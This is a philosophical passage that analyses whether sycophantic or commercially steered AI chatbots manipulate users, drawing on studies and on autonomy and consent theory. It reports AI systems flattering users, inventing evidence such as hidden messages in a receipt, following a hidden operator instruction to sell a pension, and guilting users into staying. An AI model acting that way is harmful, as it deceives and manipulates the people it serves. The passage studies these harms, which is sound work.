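In a 2025 experiment by Rathje and colleagues, summarised by Morrin and colleagues, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more certain and their political attitudes more extreme. A disagreeable chatbot tended to lower their certainty. Participants tended to see the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and preferred to keep using it, although it gave them a one-sided selection of facts.

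*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) studied conflicts between people. Participants who received sycophantic replies were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict than those who received non-sycophantic ones. The difference was 28% in a study based on a hypothetical chat and 10% in a study with a live chat. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its replies higher and said they were more likely to return to it.

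The live result is the smaller of the two, but it deserves more weight because it is closer to real use. Both figures compare sycophantic replies with non-sycophantic ones, so they don't show whether flattery made people less willing to make up than they would have been without a chatbot. They also rely on people saying they would apologise, which is easier than doing it.

The same paper suggests a possible explanation, which is that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. In the inventor's case, an assessor could count how many of the 300 conversations include an innocent reason for the colleagues' behaviour. If hardly any do, the assistant may have helped turn a disagreement into a resignation, even if it made no false claims.

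### The case for saying that agreement is not manipulation

The simplest defence of the inventor's assistant is that it wasn't steering him anywhere. If he had decided that his colleagues were honest, it would presumably have agreed with that too. The investor's assistant, by contrast, pushes the same pension whatever the investor thinks at the start. On this view, an assistant manipulates a user only if it pushes them in a direction that didn't come from the user.

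People also seek out agreement, sometimes by asking for it outright, and nobody calls a friend manipulative merely for taking their side. *DelusionEval* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which a user with a collection of supposed breakthroughs, including one said to break a standard form of encryption, told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to be optimistic rather than conservative. The model gave an "optimistic" valuation. The valuation may have been absurd, but the user knew it would err on the high side.

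Third, the judgment depends on what would have happened if the assistant had disagreed. Mehta and colleagues cite clinical work suggesting that contradicting a delusion often doesn't help. If the inventor would have dismissed every objection, the assistant's agreement made little difference to his belief, and it would be odd to say the assistant manipulated him into resigning.

### The case for saying that it can be

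The defence is incomplete because an assistant that strengthens whatever its users already think still changes them in a predictable way, even if it doesn't push them all towards the same conclusion. It makes them more certain, as in Rathje's experiment. That change may matter more than the content of the belief. A man who only grumbles when he is 20% sure that his colleagues are working against him may resign once he is 89% sure.

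Predictable agreement can also count as manipulation under the indifference account. It comes close to counting under the trickery account, because the inventor falsely believes that the assistant's agreement depends on whether he is right.

A second inventor might receive the same 300 replies while his colleagues really are suppressing his work. His belief is true, but the assistant gave him no better grounds for it than it gave the first inventor, so if the replies manipulated the first man, they manipulated him too. An assessor who would accuse the assistant only in the first case is probably reacting to the outcome.

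This reasoning makes it too easy to call an assistant manipulative. People misjudge the reliability of all sorts of sources, and a source doesn't manipulate them just by being less reliable than they think. It seems more reasonable to call the assistant manipulative only if it did something to create or protect the mistake. For example, it might have told the inventor that it had weighed the evidence impartially when it had only repeated his account, or told him that colleagues who doubted him were part of the plot.

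Augustin and colleagues describe a real exchange of this kind, drawing on media reports. A user asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food. The chatbot agreed that the receipt needed analysis, then claimed to find references to the user's mother, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. It had invented this evidence, which no honest adviser could offer as a reason for belief. On the trickery account, inventing evidence is much closer to manipulation than agreeing with the user is, although someone who thinks manipulation requires an intention to deceive would still object.

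By this standard, the inventor's case as described isn't manipulation. The assistant agreed, and nothing shows that it made up evidence or posed as an independent check. The transcripts could easily change that verdict, since 300 conversations probably contain more than plain agreement.

### Negligence and failure of care

Even if the assistant didn't manipulate the inventor, it may have let him down, and the company may be to blame for negligence. In the everyday sense, negligence means failing to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. To judge it, an assessor needs to find out what the company knew about sycophancy, what it could have done about it and whether that would have helped. The assessor doesn't have to settle what the assistant was aiming at or whether it bypassed anyone's reason.

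*AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, a letter to a psychiatric journal, argues that developers knowingly give chatbots a conversational interface despite decades of research on how people respond to such interfaces. It objects to treating users' delusions as a problem of poor user education. This argument about responsibility is not evidence that any one company ignored a warning.

Commercial pressure makes it more important to ask what a company knew. Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* cites Osler as noting that users objected when OpenAI released a less sycophantic model in August 2025, and that the company then promised to make it "warmer and friendlier". A warm assistant can still disagree, so the promise doesn't prove that OpenAI chose flattery over accuracy. But if a company made its assistant agreeable again to keep its users, knowing that some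 of them were becoming deluded, it could be accused not just of negligence but of the kind of recklessness that Baron counts as manipulation.

Failure of care is a different charge, and it depends on the role someone has taken on. *Fatal deception* points out that a therapist validates a patient's emotions but challenges distorted thinking, and that validation without challenge risks colluding with the illness. It applies this standard to lawsuits against AI companies. One involves Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity worker who believed he had invented a way to travel faster than light. A chatbot allegedly confirmed this belief.

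A bartender who nods along to the same story hasn't failed in a duty of care, because bartenders don't have the duty that therapists do. A general assistant that someone uses to draft emails is more like the bartender. It becomes more like the therapist if the operator advertises emotional support, or if the assistant tells the inventor that it is looking after him. An assessor would therefore need to see the marketing as well as the transcripts.

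Care also doesn't require the assistant to tell him he is wrong, which it may not know. It could have acknowledged how painful it is to feel shut out, asked what evidence would change his mind, and suggested that he show his work to someone outside the company before resigning. If it did these things regularly and he ignored them, the argument that it failed to care for him is weak, even if it later agreed with him about his colleagues.

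## Are the beliefs and commitments still the user's own?

A company accused of manipulation could point to a donor who is glad about her pledge, an investor who likes his pension, an inventor who doesn't regret resigning, or a user of an AI companion who enjoys her subscription. If adults approve of how they have changed, an assessor needs a good reason to call the change manipulation. The reason might be that the user would have chosen differently without the system and would have been right to, or that the system produced the approval along with the change.

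### How the user would have changed anyway

The easiest baseline to find is the user's starting state, because the early conversations often show what the user thought then. But not every departure from it is suspect. As Carroll and colleagues point out, people also change without manipulation, often for the better, for example when a news service brings their beliefs up to date.

Comparing a user with her starting state can also miss influence. Perhaps the companion user was getting over a break-up in January and, without the app, would have been going out twice a week by summer. If the app kept her as lonely as she was in January, it affected her a great deal, but the comparison would show no change.

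In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) ask how users would have changed without the system's steering. They call these changes natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes in someone who could see all available content and choose freely from it. Since nobody can do that, they approximate it with a recommender that shows items at random. They also consider comparing users with how they were at the start, but call this baseline "very crude".

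Their measure separates a user's satisfaction from the system's influence on it. It scores what the user chose by the user's present preferences, then subtracts the score the same choice would get by the preferences the user would have had without the system's influence. For example, the companion user might rate an evening with the app 8 out of 10 but would have rated it 3 if she had never used the app. A satisfaction survey would record only the 8, but an assessor also has to explain the gap of 5.

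In the researchers' simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 when judged by the users' changed preferences and −1.09 when judged by their natural ones. When training also penalised departures from the natural shifts and the starting state, the scores were 5.28 and 4.57. The simulated users' natural preferences drifted away from where the unpenalised recommender pushed them, so comparing them only with the starting state would have understated its influence. The users followed a model of preference change that the researchers had chosen, in a setting designed to reward manipulation, so the results show that the measure can work but not how real people change.

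Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a similar baseline to design safer systems. They call part of the world, such as someone's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. In training, the system earns reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action, so it gains nothing by changing the user's beliefs. It may still change them as a side effect. The baseline also depends on which default action the designers choose.

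Neither proposal applies directly to conversation. A chatbot that replied at random would talk nonsense, so an assessor has to compare the user's life with some other baseline, such as life with no assistant or with a different one. A life without an assistant isn't free of influence. The inventor might have found an online forum where people were even more certain about his colleagues. A natural-shift baseline therefore helps an assessor estimate how much difference the system made, but not judge whether the difference was bad.

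### What the user would choose with information and time

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a baseline that depends on the user's own judgement. He calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move a person's choice further from what they would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", and deceptive if it does the same to their beliefs. In these conditions, the person has seen all the relevant information available to humanity, for instance on the public internet, and has had enough time to think, given the difficulty of the question.

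Tarsney deliberately keeps these conditions modest. The person doesn't have to reason well or draw the right conclusions. An assessor could therefore come close to creating them, perhaps by giving the donor detailed information on charities and household finances and a few free weekends to study it.

To endorse a choice is to judge it appropriate for someone in the person's actual position. A fully informed investor would not need to do more research, but could still say that an investor who knew as little as this one should have compared other pensions before signing.

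For beliefs, "further" can be measured in percentage points. Say the inventor first gave his theory a 20% chance of being true, and full information would have raised this to 30%. If the assistant's replies raise it to 89%, they move him in the right direction but leave him 59 points from his informed view instead of 10, so they are deceptive by Tarsney's definition. For choices, Tarsney compares what the person did after the statement with what they would have done without it. The statement is manipulative if the person, under semi-ideal conditions, would consider the choice they made after it the worse of the two.

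This test is attractive for judging AI systems because it doesn't require an intention. It doesn't require concealment either, so it can cover open pressure. But in the investor's case, even under semi-ideal conditions, the investor would learn what rival pensions charge but not about the secret instruction, which isn't public information. If the product still looked good to them, the assistant would, surprisingly, pass the test. Tarsney separately proposes that AI-generated content should carry a record of the prompt that produced it, which would reveal the instruction.

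The inventor's case has a similar gap, because there is no public record of what his colleagues said in private. The companion user probably already knows most of the relevant facts about her app and her friends, so in her case the test depends mainly on what she would decide after time to think.

Tarsney considers it unrealistic to run such comparisons on a large scale, since evaluating even one model would take thousands of hours of human work. A rough version for one person with a lot at stake would be feasible.

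### Why reasonable baselines can disagree about the donor

Suppose the donor used to give 1% of their income and, without the assistant, would have given 2% after a pay rise. Compared with that natural shift, the 10% pledge is a big departure. But after reading the folder, the donor might say that 10% is the right amount. In that case, by Tarsney's test, the assistant moved the donor towards their own informed choice.

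Both baselines are reasonable, and their results differ because they measure different things. The natural shift shows how much the assistant changed the donor, while the semi-ideal choice shows whether the donor would accept the change if well informed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues treat a large departure as a reason to investigate. They admit that their measure will penalise some harmless systems, and it would penalise a good teacher too.

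The semi-ideal baseline seems more relevant to a verdict on the donor's case, since asking for arguments would be pointless if they were never allowed to change anything. But if the assistant exaggerated how happy giving makes people, it was deceptive about that, even if the donor would endorse the pledge. An assessor also has to check separately for exaggerated guilt, because a choice that the donor would endorse anyway doesn't count as manipulation under Tarsney's test.

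### Approving of one's own desires

Theories of autonomy, or self-government, are about how users relate to the beliefs and desires they actually have, whereas baselines compare users with the people they might have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual conditions for autonomy into competence, such as the ability to reason and control oneself, and authenticity, which means that what moves a person is in some sense their own. Nothing in the four cases suggests that the users lack competence, so the dispute is about authenticity.

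Harry Frankfurt's answer is that people govern themselves when they are moved by desires they want to be moved by. On this view, an addict who gives in to her craving governs herself if she is content with it, but not if she hates it. Gerald Dworkin held a similar view, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he later stopped requiring that people identify with their desires and instead required that they be able to ask whether they do.

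Frankfurt's test is too easy for the companion user to pass. She passes if she wants to spend her evenings with the app and is happy that she does, however she came to feel that way. The test can also be too strict. Many of our faults are clearly our own even though we disapprove of them, so her need for the app may still be hers even if she is slightly ashamed of it.

Dworkin's revision suggests that an assessor could look for whether the user had opportunities to question her attachment to the app. The companion user may have wondered in the fifth month whether she wanted to depend on it so much. If the app expressed sadness every time she raised this, she kept the capacity to question her attachment but had little opportunity to use it there. The assessor can say this without suggesting that she is incapable of running her life, because a person can lack autonomy in just one area. The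 encyclopedia gives the example of smokers who govern themselves in general but can't control their smoking.

### How the user came to hold the belief

In 1995 Alfred Mele published an example that poses a problem for any test based only on a person's present state of mind. Ann is a philosopher who works very hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean, who wants more publications, has Beth brainwashed overnight into sharing Ann's values. When Beth reflects on these values, she approves of them, just as Ann does. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous in holding these values but Beth isn't, because of how she acquired them.

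Most people probably agree about Beth, but what her case shows about chatbots is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "global" manipulation, which reprograms most of a person's mind, from everyday tactics such as guilt trips, and reports that few philosophers have explored how the two relate. Six months with a companion app falls somewhere between them. The app leaves most of the user's values alone, and she can argue with it, which Beth couldn't do with her brainwashers. Beth's case still shows that two people can approve of the same values equally sincerely and yet differ in autonomy.

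John Christman made the person's history part of the test. Roughly, an attitude is a person's own if they would not reject how they came to hold it, as long as nothing distorts their judgement when they think about that history. An assessor could apply this test by going through the record with each user. The donor might read the stories about one child and not object. The investor would probably object on reading the secret instruction. The inventor might be shaken to see that the assistant agreed just as readily with a user who defended the colleagues.

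This differs from asking whether the influence would have survived disclosure, because it concerns what the person thinks of the process rather than what they would have done had they known about it. It can be too strict. Someone may have started going to the opera to impress a snobbish boyfriend and be embarrassed about that now, but still love opera, and that love seems to be their own. It is better to ask whether learning how they came to hold an attitude makes the person want to give it up.

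A deeper difficulty is saying which histories are acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) warns that it is hard to distinguish reasoning that supports autonomy from reasoning that undermines it without relying on the very idea of autonomy being explained. An assessor can partly avoid this circularity by naming specific defects, such as a concealed sponsor or invented evidence, but then the judgment rests mostly on those defects and a general theory of autonomy adds little.

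### Dependence and standing

On relational accounts, autonomy depends on a person's position among other people as well as on their state of mind. Marina Oshana holds that people aren't autonomous if others have too much control over them, even if they freely chose the arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes a standard example, Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. She may be perfectly happy, but on Oshana's view that doesn't settle whether she is autonomous.

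Applied to the companion user, the account brings in facts that a satisfaction survey would miss. The operator can change the companion's personality, raise the price or close the service, and the user can do little about it. This matters more if the companion is the only one she confides in. She may also have come to trust her own judgement less. Paul Benson, among others, thinks autonomy requires some self-trust, so an assessor could check whether she now consults the app about small matters she used to decide alone.

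However, such accounts can deny autonomy to anyone whose way of life the assessor dislikes. A person can freely choose to live under someone else's authority, as in a religious order. Philosophers disagree even about the standard examples. Khader (2020) notes that some accept that a woman can autonomously endorse the belief that wives should be submissive, while others think any theory that allows this must be wrong. An assessor who bases a finding of manipulation on Oshana's view therefore takes a side in an unresolved dispute about good lives.

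Andrea Westlund's version is easier to apply. As Wilder summarises it, a person is autonomous only if she holds herself open to criticism from other people, whatever she believes. The inventor would pass if he listened to a sceptical friend and gave reasons for disagreeing. If he only forwarded the assistant's replies, or treated every doubt as evidence that the friend had joined the plot, his belief would look much less like his own. But many people are stubborn without a chatbot's influence, so the assessor would need to know whether he argued differently before he used the assistant.

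### Approval that the system may have produced

Long influence may produce the same endorsement that is supposed to show it wasn't manipulative. If the app has changed the companion user's idea of good company, she will be judging by that changed idea when she reflects and says she prefers the app to her friends.

Manipulation that can distort a person's desires can also distort what they think of those desires, which is a known problem for Frankfurt's approach. Asking whether the person approves of their approval leads to an infinite regress, because each further judgement could be distorted too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt tried to stop the regress first with "decisive commitments" and later with "satisfaction", an absence of restlessness about one's motives. Neither helps much with an assistant trained to win approval,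 because it may leave users content whether or not it has treated them well.

Tarsney's test also has this problem when an assessor applies it after months of use. Information and time can correct a false belief about pension fees, but they don't remove an attachment, and the semi-ideal user will bring that attachment to the decision. The result may depend on whether the assessor imagines giving the information to the user as they were before those months or as they are now.

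The system may have shaped the standards by which the user judges its influence. If the user would probably approve of that influence whether or not it was manipulative, their approval is weak evidence that it wasn't. The approval may still be correct, since parents and teachers also shape the standards by which people later judge their upbringing, and we don't usually conclude that nobody's values are their own. Rejection is stronger evidence, because the user has reached it in spite of the influence. Even then, the assessor should ask whether something else prompted it, such as a newspaper story that turned the user against AI in general.

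### Looking for independent approval

An assessor could ask what the user's earlier self would have thought of the change, and old messages may offer evidence. Perhaps the companion user wrote in her second week that she would quit if she ever started cancelling on friends. This is good evidence of a standard she held before the app could have changed it much. But she isn't bound by it, because people can govern themselves while acting out of character or abandoning earlier plans and even the values behind them. It is more useful to ask whether she can explain why she changed her mind in a way that would have made sense to her in that second week, such as "My friends had been unkind for years, and I finally admitted it." If she had agreed in advance to be changed, that would raise the separate issue of consent.

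Time away from an assistant can help show whether it prolonged a belief, but is weaker evidence that the belief is the user's own. If the inventor still believes in the plot after a month without the assistant, he may still be judging it by his changed standards. If the companion user feels miserable without the app, she may be dependent on it, or she may miss it as people miss anything they enjoy. A month without one product is a modest request, but the assessor shouldn't ask for more detachment than that. Critics of autonomy theories have long objected that nobody can step back from every relationship that formed them.

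Outside advice brings in standards that the system hasn't shaped. The adviser should have no stake in the result, which excludes the inventor's colleagues and perhaps the friends who want the companion user back at their weekly get-together. A second chatbot's agreement adds little if similar training has made it just as agreeable.

Users could also ask the assistant whether they would change their minds after a day of independent research, as Owain Evans and colleagues propose. Tarsney finds this useful but not sufficient, because an unwary user may never ask, and a capable system could build so much trust that it doesn't occur to the user to ask.

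Finally, the assessor can compare the user with similar people. In a hypothetical comparison, 1,000 employees with grievances like the inventor's use a sycophantic assistant, and 1,000 others with similar grievances don't. Within a year, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second resign. If the groups are otherwise alike and the assistant never talks anyone out of resigning, it accounts for 20 of the 60 resignations. The assessor can't tell from these figures whether the inventor is one of the 20. Heavy users may also differ from others in unmeasured ways, and people who use no assistant will become harder to find.

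These checks have different weaknesses, so they are most persuasive when they agree. If the donor stands by the pledge after a month away from the assistant, defends it to a sceptical accountant and gives reasons they would have recognised four months ago, the assessor has little reason to doubt that the pledge is the donor's own. If the user fails every check, the assessor has good grounds for disregarding the user's satisfaction, but still has to show that the system was responsible.

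### What is different about commitments

A commitment changes the user's situation as well as their mind, which makes later approval harder to interpret.

People often reach a large commitment by small steps. The donor might refuse to go from 1% to 10% but agree to 4%, then 7%, then 10%, because each amount looks moderate next to the last. They would then have approved every step without considering the full increase. An assessor who resets the baseline each month will miss this, so they should compare the user's current commitments with those at the start of the relationship. Small steps can also be sensible, since they let people find out whether they can afford a change. The assessor should check whether the assistant used them for that purpose, for example by asking after each increase how the donor was managing and accepting an answer of "badly".

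Sunk costs are money or effort that a person can't recover whatever they do next. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that draws users into a long video series, which they then finish because of the time they have already put in. The companion user may likewise open the app because she has paid for the year. But not everything she has invested is sunk. If the app remembers six months of her life, she would lose something useful by leaving, and it is reasonable for her to consider that.

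Commitments also become part of how people see themselves. Once the inventor has told his family that he resigned on principle, doubting the theory means doubting himself, so he has a new motive to keep believing it. What he wrote in the week before he resigned is therefore better evidence than anything he says afterwards. But it isn't irrational to stand by a decision partly because one has made it. Some accounts of autonomy treat long-term plans and cares as part of a person's own point of view, so the persistence of a commitment is not in itself a sign of manipulation.

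Alternatives can also disappear after a person makes a commitment. The inventor's employer fills his post, and the companion user's friends stop inviting her. Continuing may now be the best option either of them has, and a fully informed person in their position might endorse it even if the original choice was a bad one. An assessor who uses Tarsney's test on a commitment should therefore apply it to the circumstances on the day the person made it.

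### Exit and reversal

How easily the user can leave is among the most accessible evidence, because an assessor can try leaving. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses "sludge", which the encyclopedia describes as deliberately making an action harder than necessary to discourage people from taking it. If the companion user could subscribe in two taps but has to phone an office to cancel, the operator is evidently not relying on her wish to stay. If many users cancel as soon as somebody explains how, the obstacles were probably a large part of why they had stayed.

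However, a system can still be manipulating a user who is free to leave. Participants in the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues could leave whenever they liked, but the manipulative replies still delayed them. Over months, influence may also remove the wish to leave, and then it hardly matters how easy leaving is. For example, the companion user can cancel today, but she has fewer evenings out than she had in January.

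A commitment that is hard to leave isn't proof of manipulation either. Mortgages and marriages are hard to leave, and a pledge is valuable partly because it binds a donor in weaker moments. Regret is also ambiguous. If an investor wants to get rid of a pension after the stock market falls, they may only be reacting to the fall.

An assessor can often learn more from which option the system favoured when several would have served the user's purpose. The inventor could have taken unpaid leave to test his discovery, the companion user could have paid by the month, and the donor could have tried giving 10% for a year before promising it for life. An assistant that mentions such options helps the user find out whether the commitment suits them. If it instead repeatedly steers the user towards the least reversible option, with no benefit to them, it makes a mistake harder to correct. The assessor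 can check this in the transcripts without first deciding which of the user's values are authentic.

### Overruling a satisfied adult

Many people will find this presumptuous. The companion user is an adult who breaks no law and likes her app. Someone who tells her that her contentment isn't really hers claims to know her mind better than she does. The same reasoning could discredit any conversion or unusual friendship that an assessor disapproved of.

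Paternalism is interfering with someone against their will for their own good. According to the encyclopedia, respect for autonomy counts against it even when a person is partly under outside pressure. As long as she can still consider her options and choose, overruling her shows less respect than letting her make her own mistakes, though it may sometimes be justified. Tarsney adds the political worry that if AI systems acted on an objective standard of what is good for people, their developers or regulators would in practice set that standard.

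The objection is a convincing reason not to take the app away from her, and not to conclude that she was manipulated merely because her new life looks worse from outside. It is a weaker reason not to examine what the company did. She is the best authority on whether she wants to keep using the app, but she may not know why it says it is sad, or whether it says so more often when she is about to go out. Similarly, the investor may not know about the secret instruction. An assessor can find that a company manipulated a user and still leave the user free to keep the product.

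A companion user who liked the app's sad messages would have a fair complaint if a regulator made the operator remove them for the sake of users like her. Tarsney prefers to add information and leave the choice with the user, which he calls "minimal paternalism". Here, that could mean showing her what the app said on the evenings she stayed in and letting her decide what to make of it.

An assessor can accept her decision and still conclude that she was manipulated. Othello believes Iago's lies and kills his wife, yet the encyclopedia still treats the killing as his own act. If people can be manipulated and still act autonomously, showing that a commitment is the user's own doesn't settle whether the system obtained it fairly.

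## Can a user consent to being changed?

The donor asked the assistant to argue for giving, and the other three users also agreed to something, if only by tapping "accept" when they opened an account. Consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, as when a patient lets a surgeon cut her open. So an assessor has to ask whether users can give an AI system permission to change them, and how far that permission goes.

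### What valid consent requires

Most work on consent comes from medicine. Faden, Beauchamp and King's influential 1986 chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* defines informed consent as an autonomous authorisation. A patient gives it if she substantially understands what she is agreeing to, is substantially free from control by others, and intentionally authorises a professional to go ahead.

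On this account, consent depends on what the person understands, not on what anyone has disclosed. A doctor who needs an operation she has often performed can consent without an explanation, while another patient may hear a full explanation and understand none of it. A company therefore can't prove that a user consented just by producing the notice it showed her.

Authorising an act also means using one's own authority to give someone else the right to do it, and taking on some responsibility for the result. A child who lets the school principal spank him submits without authorising it, and patients often submit to doctors in much the same way. The donor authorised the arguments by asking for them, but the companion user who stays in because the app sounds sad may only be giving in.

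### Does manipulation defeat consent?

A user can consent to being influenced and, separately, to a commitment that results. The companion user might accept that her app displays emotions, and later agree to pay for a year. Medical ethicists have mostly discussed the second kind, where someone may have manipulated a patient into signing a form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many of them think manipulation makes such consent invalid. A deceived person doesn't understand what they are agreeing to, and a person under heavy pressure isn't free from control.

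Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, defend the narrower view that manipulation invalidates consent only if it deceives people about facts relevant to their decision. In one of their examples, a member of the Hare Krishna movement gives a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation. The passer-by has no interest in the movement but feels bad about walking on, so she donates. The member has exploited her urge to return a favour, which is disrespectful. But she knew who would get the money and could have left, so she can't demand it back the next day. They think pressure invalidates consent only when it leaves someone no reasonable alternative, such as when they are threatened with a gun.

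By this standard, the investor's consent to the purchase is probably invalid, because the operator had good reason to think the secret instruction would affect the decision. A donor who pledged out of exaggerated guilt would have given valid consent, although the assistant would have wronged them. The same is true of a companion user who renewed because the app sounded sad, unless she believed the sadness was real.

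It helps to separate the claim that an app manipulated a user from the claim that her contract is void, but requiring a threat at gunpoint seems too strict a test for whether pressure undermines consent. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, imagines Alan, who says publicly that people have a duty to volunteer for medical trials but has never joined one. Carl, a researcher with a grudge, ambushes him on live television and asks him to sign up. Alan sees what Carl is doing and says yes to avoid embarrassment. The case challenges the idea that consent is voluntary whenever the influence is transparent, easy to resist and compatible with rational decision-making. Kiener proposes that an influence of this kind undermines voluntary consent if nobody could justify it to the person being influenced.

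An operator behaves rather like Carl if it asks the companion user to renew just after the app has told her how lonely it will be. The honest justification would be "We asked you then because you would find it hard to refuse", and she would have good reason to reject it.

The claim that manipulation defeats consent also risks being circular, because some definitions of manipulation rely on consent. Carroll and colleagues, for example, suggest that influence is persuasion if people know about it and accept it. Even Mandava and Millum say the flower trick is wrong partly because it makes the woman's decision less rational without her consent. An assessor who used such a definition would have to know whether the donor consented to find out whether the assistant manipulated them, but would have to rule out manipulation to know whether the donor consented.

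An evaluator can describe the influence without mentioning consent, for example as a false claim or an appeal to unwarranted guilt, before asking whether the user permitted it. It also helps to check when the user gave permission. The donor asked for arguments before the assistant had made any, so the assistant can't have used its arguments to manipulate the donor into asking. That can't be ruled out for a second request in the third month.

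### What exactly did the user agree to?

Permission for one thing doesn't automatically extend to the next. An assessor could sort what a user has agreed to as follows.

| Object of consent | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Using the service | The companion user opens an account | Whether the app may try to influence her plans |
| Persuasion on a named subject | The donor asks for arguments for giving | Which methods the assistant may use, and how much it may ask for |
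| A particular method | The donor agrees to hear stories about individual children | Whether the stories are true, and whether the assistant may use them on other subjects |
| Change that nobody has foreseen | A user says, "Make me a better person, however you like" | What counts as better, and who decides |

Terms of service mostly concern the first row. Faden and her co-authors recognise a second meaning of informed consent, in which consent counts because it satisfies an institution's rules. A person can give consent in one sense but not the other. In their example, Carol, who is 19, decides after careful thought to give a kidney to her injured twin. She authorises the operation autonomously, but her consent is ineffective because her state sets the age for consenting to surgery at 21. Terms of service usually have the opposite problem, since a tap on "accept" may satisfy the rules even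 if the user has understood very little. Hospital staff use the phrase "consenting the patient" in this second sense, to mean getting a signature.

When the companion user accepted the terms, she may have agreed to pay a monthly fee and let the operator store her messages. If the terms include a line about "personalised and emotionally engaging replies", she may also have agreed to a warm tone, but it would be a stretch to read that line as permission to make her feel guilty about seeing her friends.

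People who accept terms without reading them are often relying on trust, which can be reasonable. Mandava and Millum discuss a research centre in Ghana that residents trusted because its earlier work had improved their health. That trust is a sensible shortcut for residents as long as a new study resembles the earlier ones. A researcher who used the centre's name to recruit for a study that served only his career would be exploiting that trust. The investor may likewise have trusted the assistant after months of impartial advice, but that trust doesn't extend to an instruction the operator added later.

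Consent can be very broad. Faden and her co-authors allow that a patient could autonomously hand all her medical decisions to a doctor. But the patient knows that the doctor's job is to look after her health, which limits what she has permitted. A user who says "change me however you like" to a system without knowing it was built to maximise subscriptions has no such limit in mind and doesn't understand what she is authorising.

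Assessors should take particular care when judging methods, because a method that bypasses someone's judgement at one point can help them use it later. In another case from Kiener, Betty refuses surgery for early cancer, partly because racial prejudice stops her trusting her Black doctor. The doctor sends a white nurse from her religious community, whom she trusts for equally bad reasons, to tell her to take the evidence seriously. Kiener thinks Betty's consent is valid if she then studies the evidence and consents because of it. A story about one child might affect the donor in the same way. If it got the donor to read about what the charity achieves, and they pledged because of what they read, the story did little harm to their consent. An assessor should be more doubtful about the consent if the donor pledged within a minute of reading the story.

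### Before, during and afterwards

Consent given before the influence begins is the most independent, because the system can't have shaped it yet, but it is also the least informed. Medical ethicists face a similar problem with advance directives, in which people say how they want to be treated if they develop dementia. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, describes the argument that such directives may carry little moral weight, since their writers can't know what the illness will be like or how it will change their preferences.

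Suppose the companion user tells the app in January, "If I ever try to quit, talk me out of it," and in June she tries to quit. The app might fairly remind her once of what she said, but her decision to quit should normally take priority, because permission she can't withdraw gives the operator control over her rather than serving her wishes.

By June she knows far more about life with the app, so her consent is better informed. It is also less independent, because she judges the app by preferences that the app may have helped to form. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew offers a way to tell when such preferences can support consent. He imagines someone whose bullying family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself. She now sincerely wants to give you an ornament you admire, yet something seems wrong with taking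 it. He contrasts her with Holt, who never wanted children but has one under pressure from a partner and society. By paying close attention to the child, Holt comes to value being a parent. Pettigrew thinks that Holt's consent to a second child would be fully effective, even though the original pressure was unjust.

He attributes the difference to how much room and how many resources each person had to make up their own mind. Threats leave little room. An environment where everyone holds the same view may leave room but deprives people of other ways of thinking. Holt was pushed into close contact with a child but remained free to dislike it.

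Pettigrew writes about unjust social pressure, so applying his idea to a chatbot extends it, but the idea fits our cases quite well. A donor who has spent four months reading about the lives of people in poverty, including criticism of aid, resembles Holt. The companion user would too if she had compared evenings with the app to evenings with her friends and found the app better company. But if she talked about her friends only with the app, and it kept agreeing that they didn't appreciate her, she had few resources for reaching a different view.

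A person's beliefs about their situation can also make their consent to pay less than voluntary. *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* argues that circumstances, and the beliefs they produce, can pressure people into a choice without removing their self-control. The companion user may be able to close the app, yet renew because she thinks nobody else would want to talk to her. An assessor would want to know whether she already believed this before using the app or learned it from the app.

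Approval given afterwards can't be permission. If a surgeon operates without asking, the patient may be grateful the next day and decide not to complain, but the surgeon still acted without her consent. Likewise, a user's later endorsement of a change is evidence about whether the change is her own, but not about whether anyone was entitled to cause it.

### Can anyone consent to new values?

The philosopher L. A. Paul's argument about transformative experiences seems to rule out any informed consent to deep change. These experiences teach people something they could only learn by having them, and also change what people care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as an example, and Paul's best-known example is becoming a parent.

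As Villiger reconstructs it, Paul's argument starts from a standard picture of rational choice. You assign a value to each possible outcome of an option, multiply it by the outcome's probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Part of an outcome's value is what it would be like to live through it, and Paul thinks you have to imagine this to assess it. If you have never had an experience of that kind, you can't imagine it, so you can't assign the outcome a value. Paul writes in *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019) that this leaves us "without an internal guide".

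For example, a new user of a companion app might think there is a 60% chance that she will become deeply attached to it and a 40% chance that she will use it casually. She values casual use at 1. If attachment turns out to be worth 8 to her, the expected value is 5.2. If it turns out to be worth −8, the expected value is −4.4. On Paul's view, she can't tell which figure to use. The experience may also change her preferences, and then she has to decide whether her present or future preferences should set the value.

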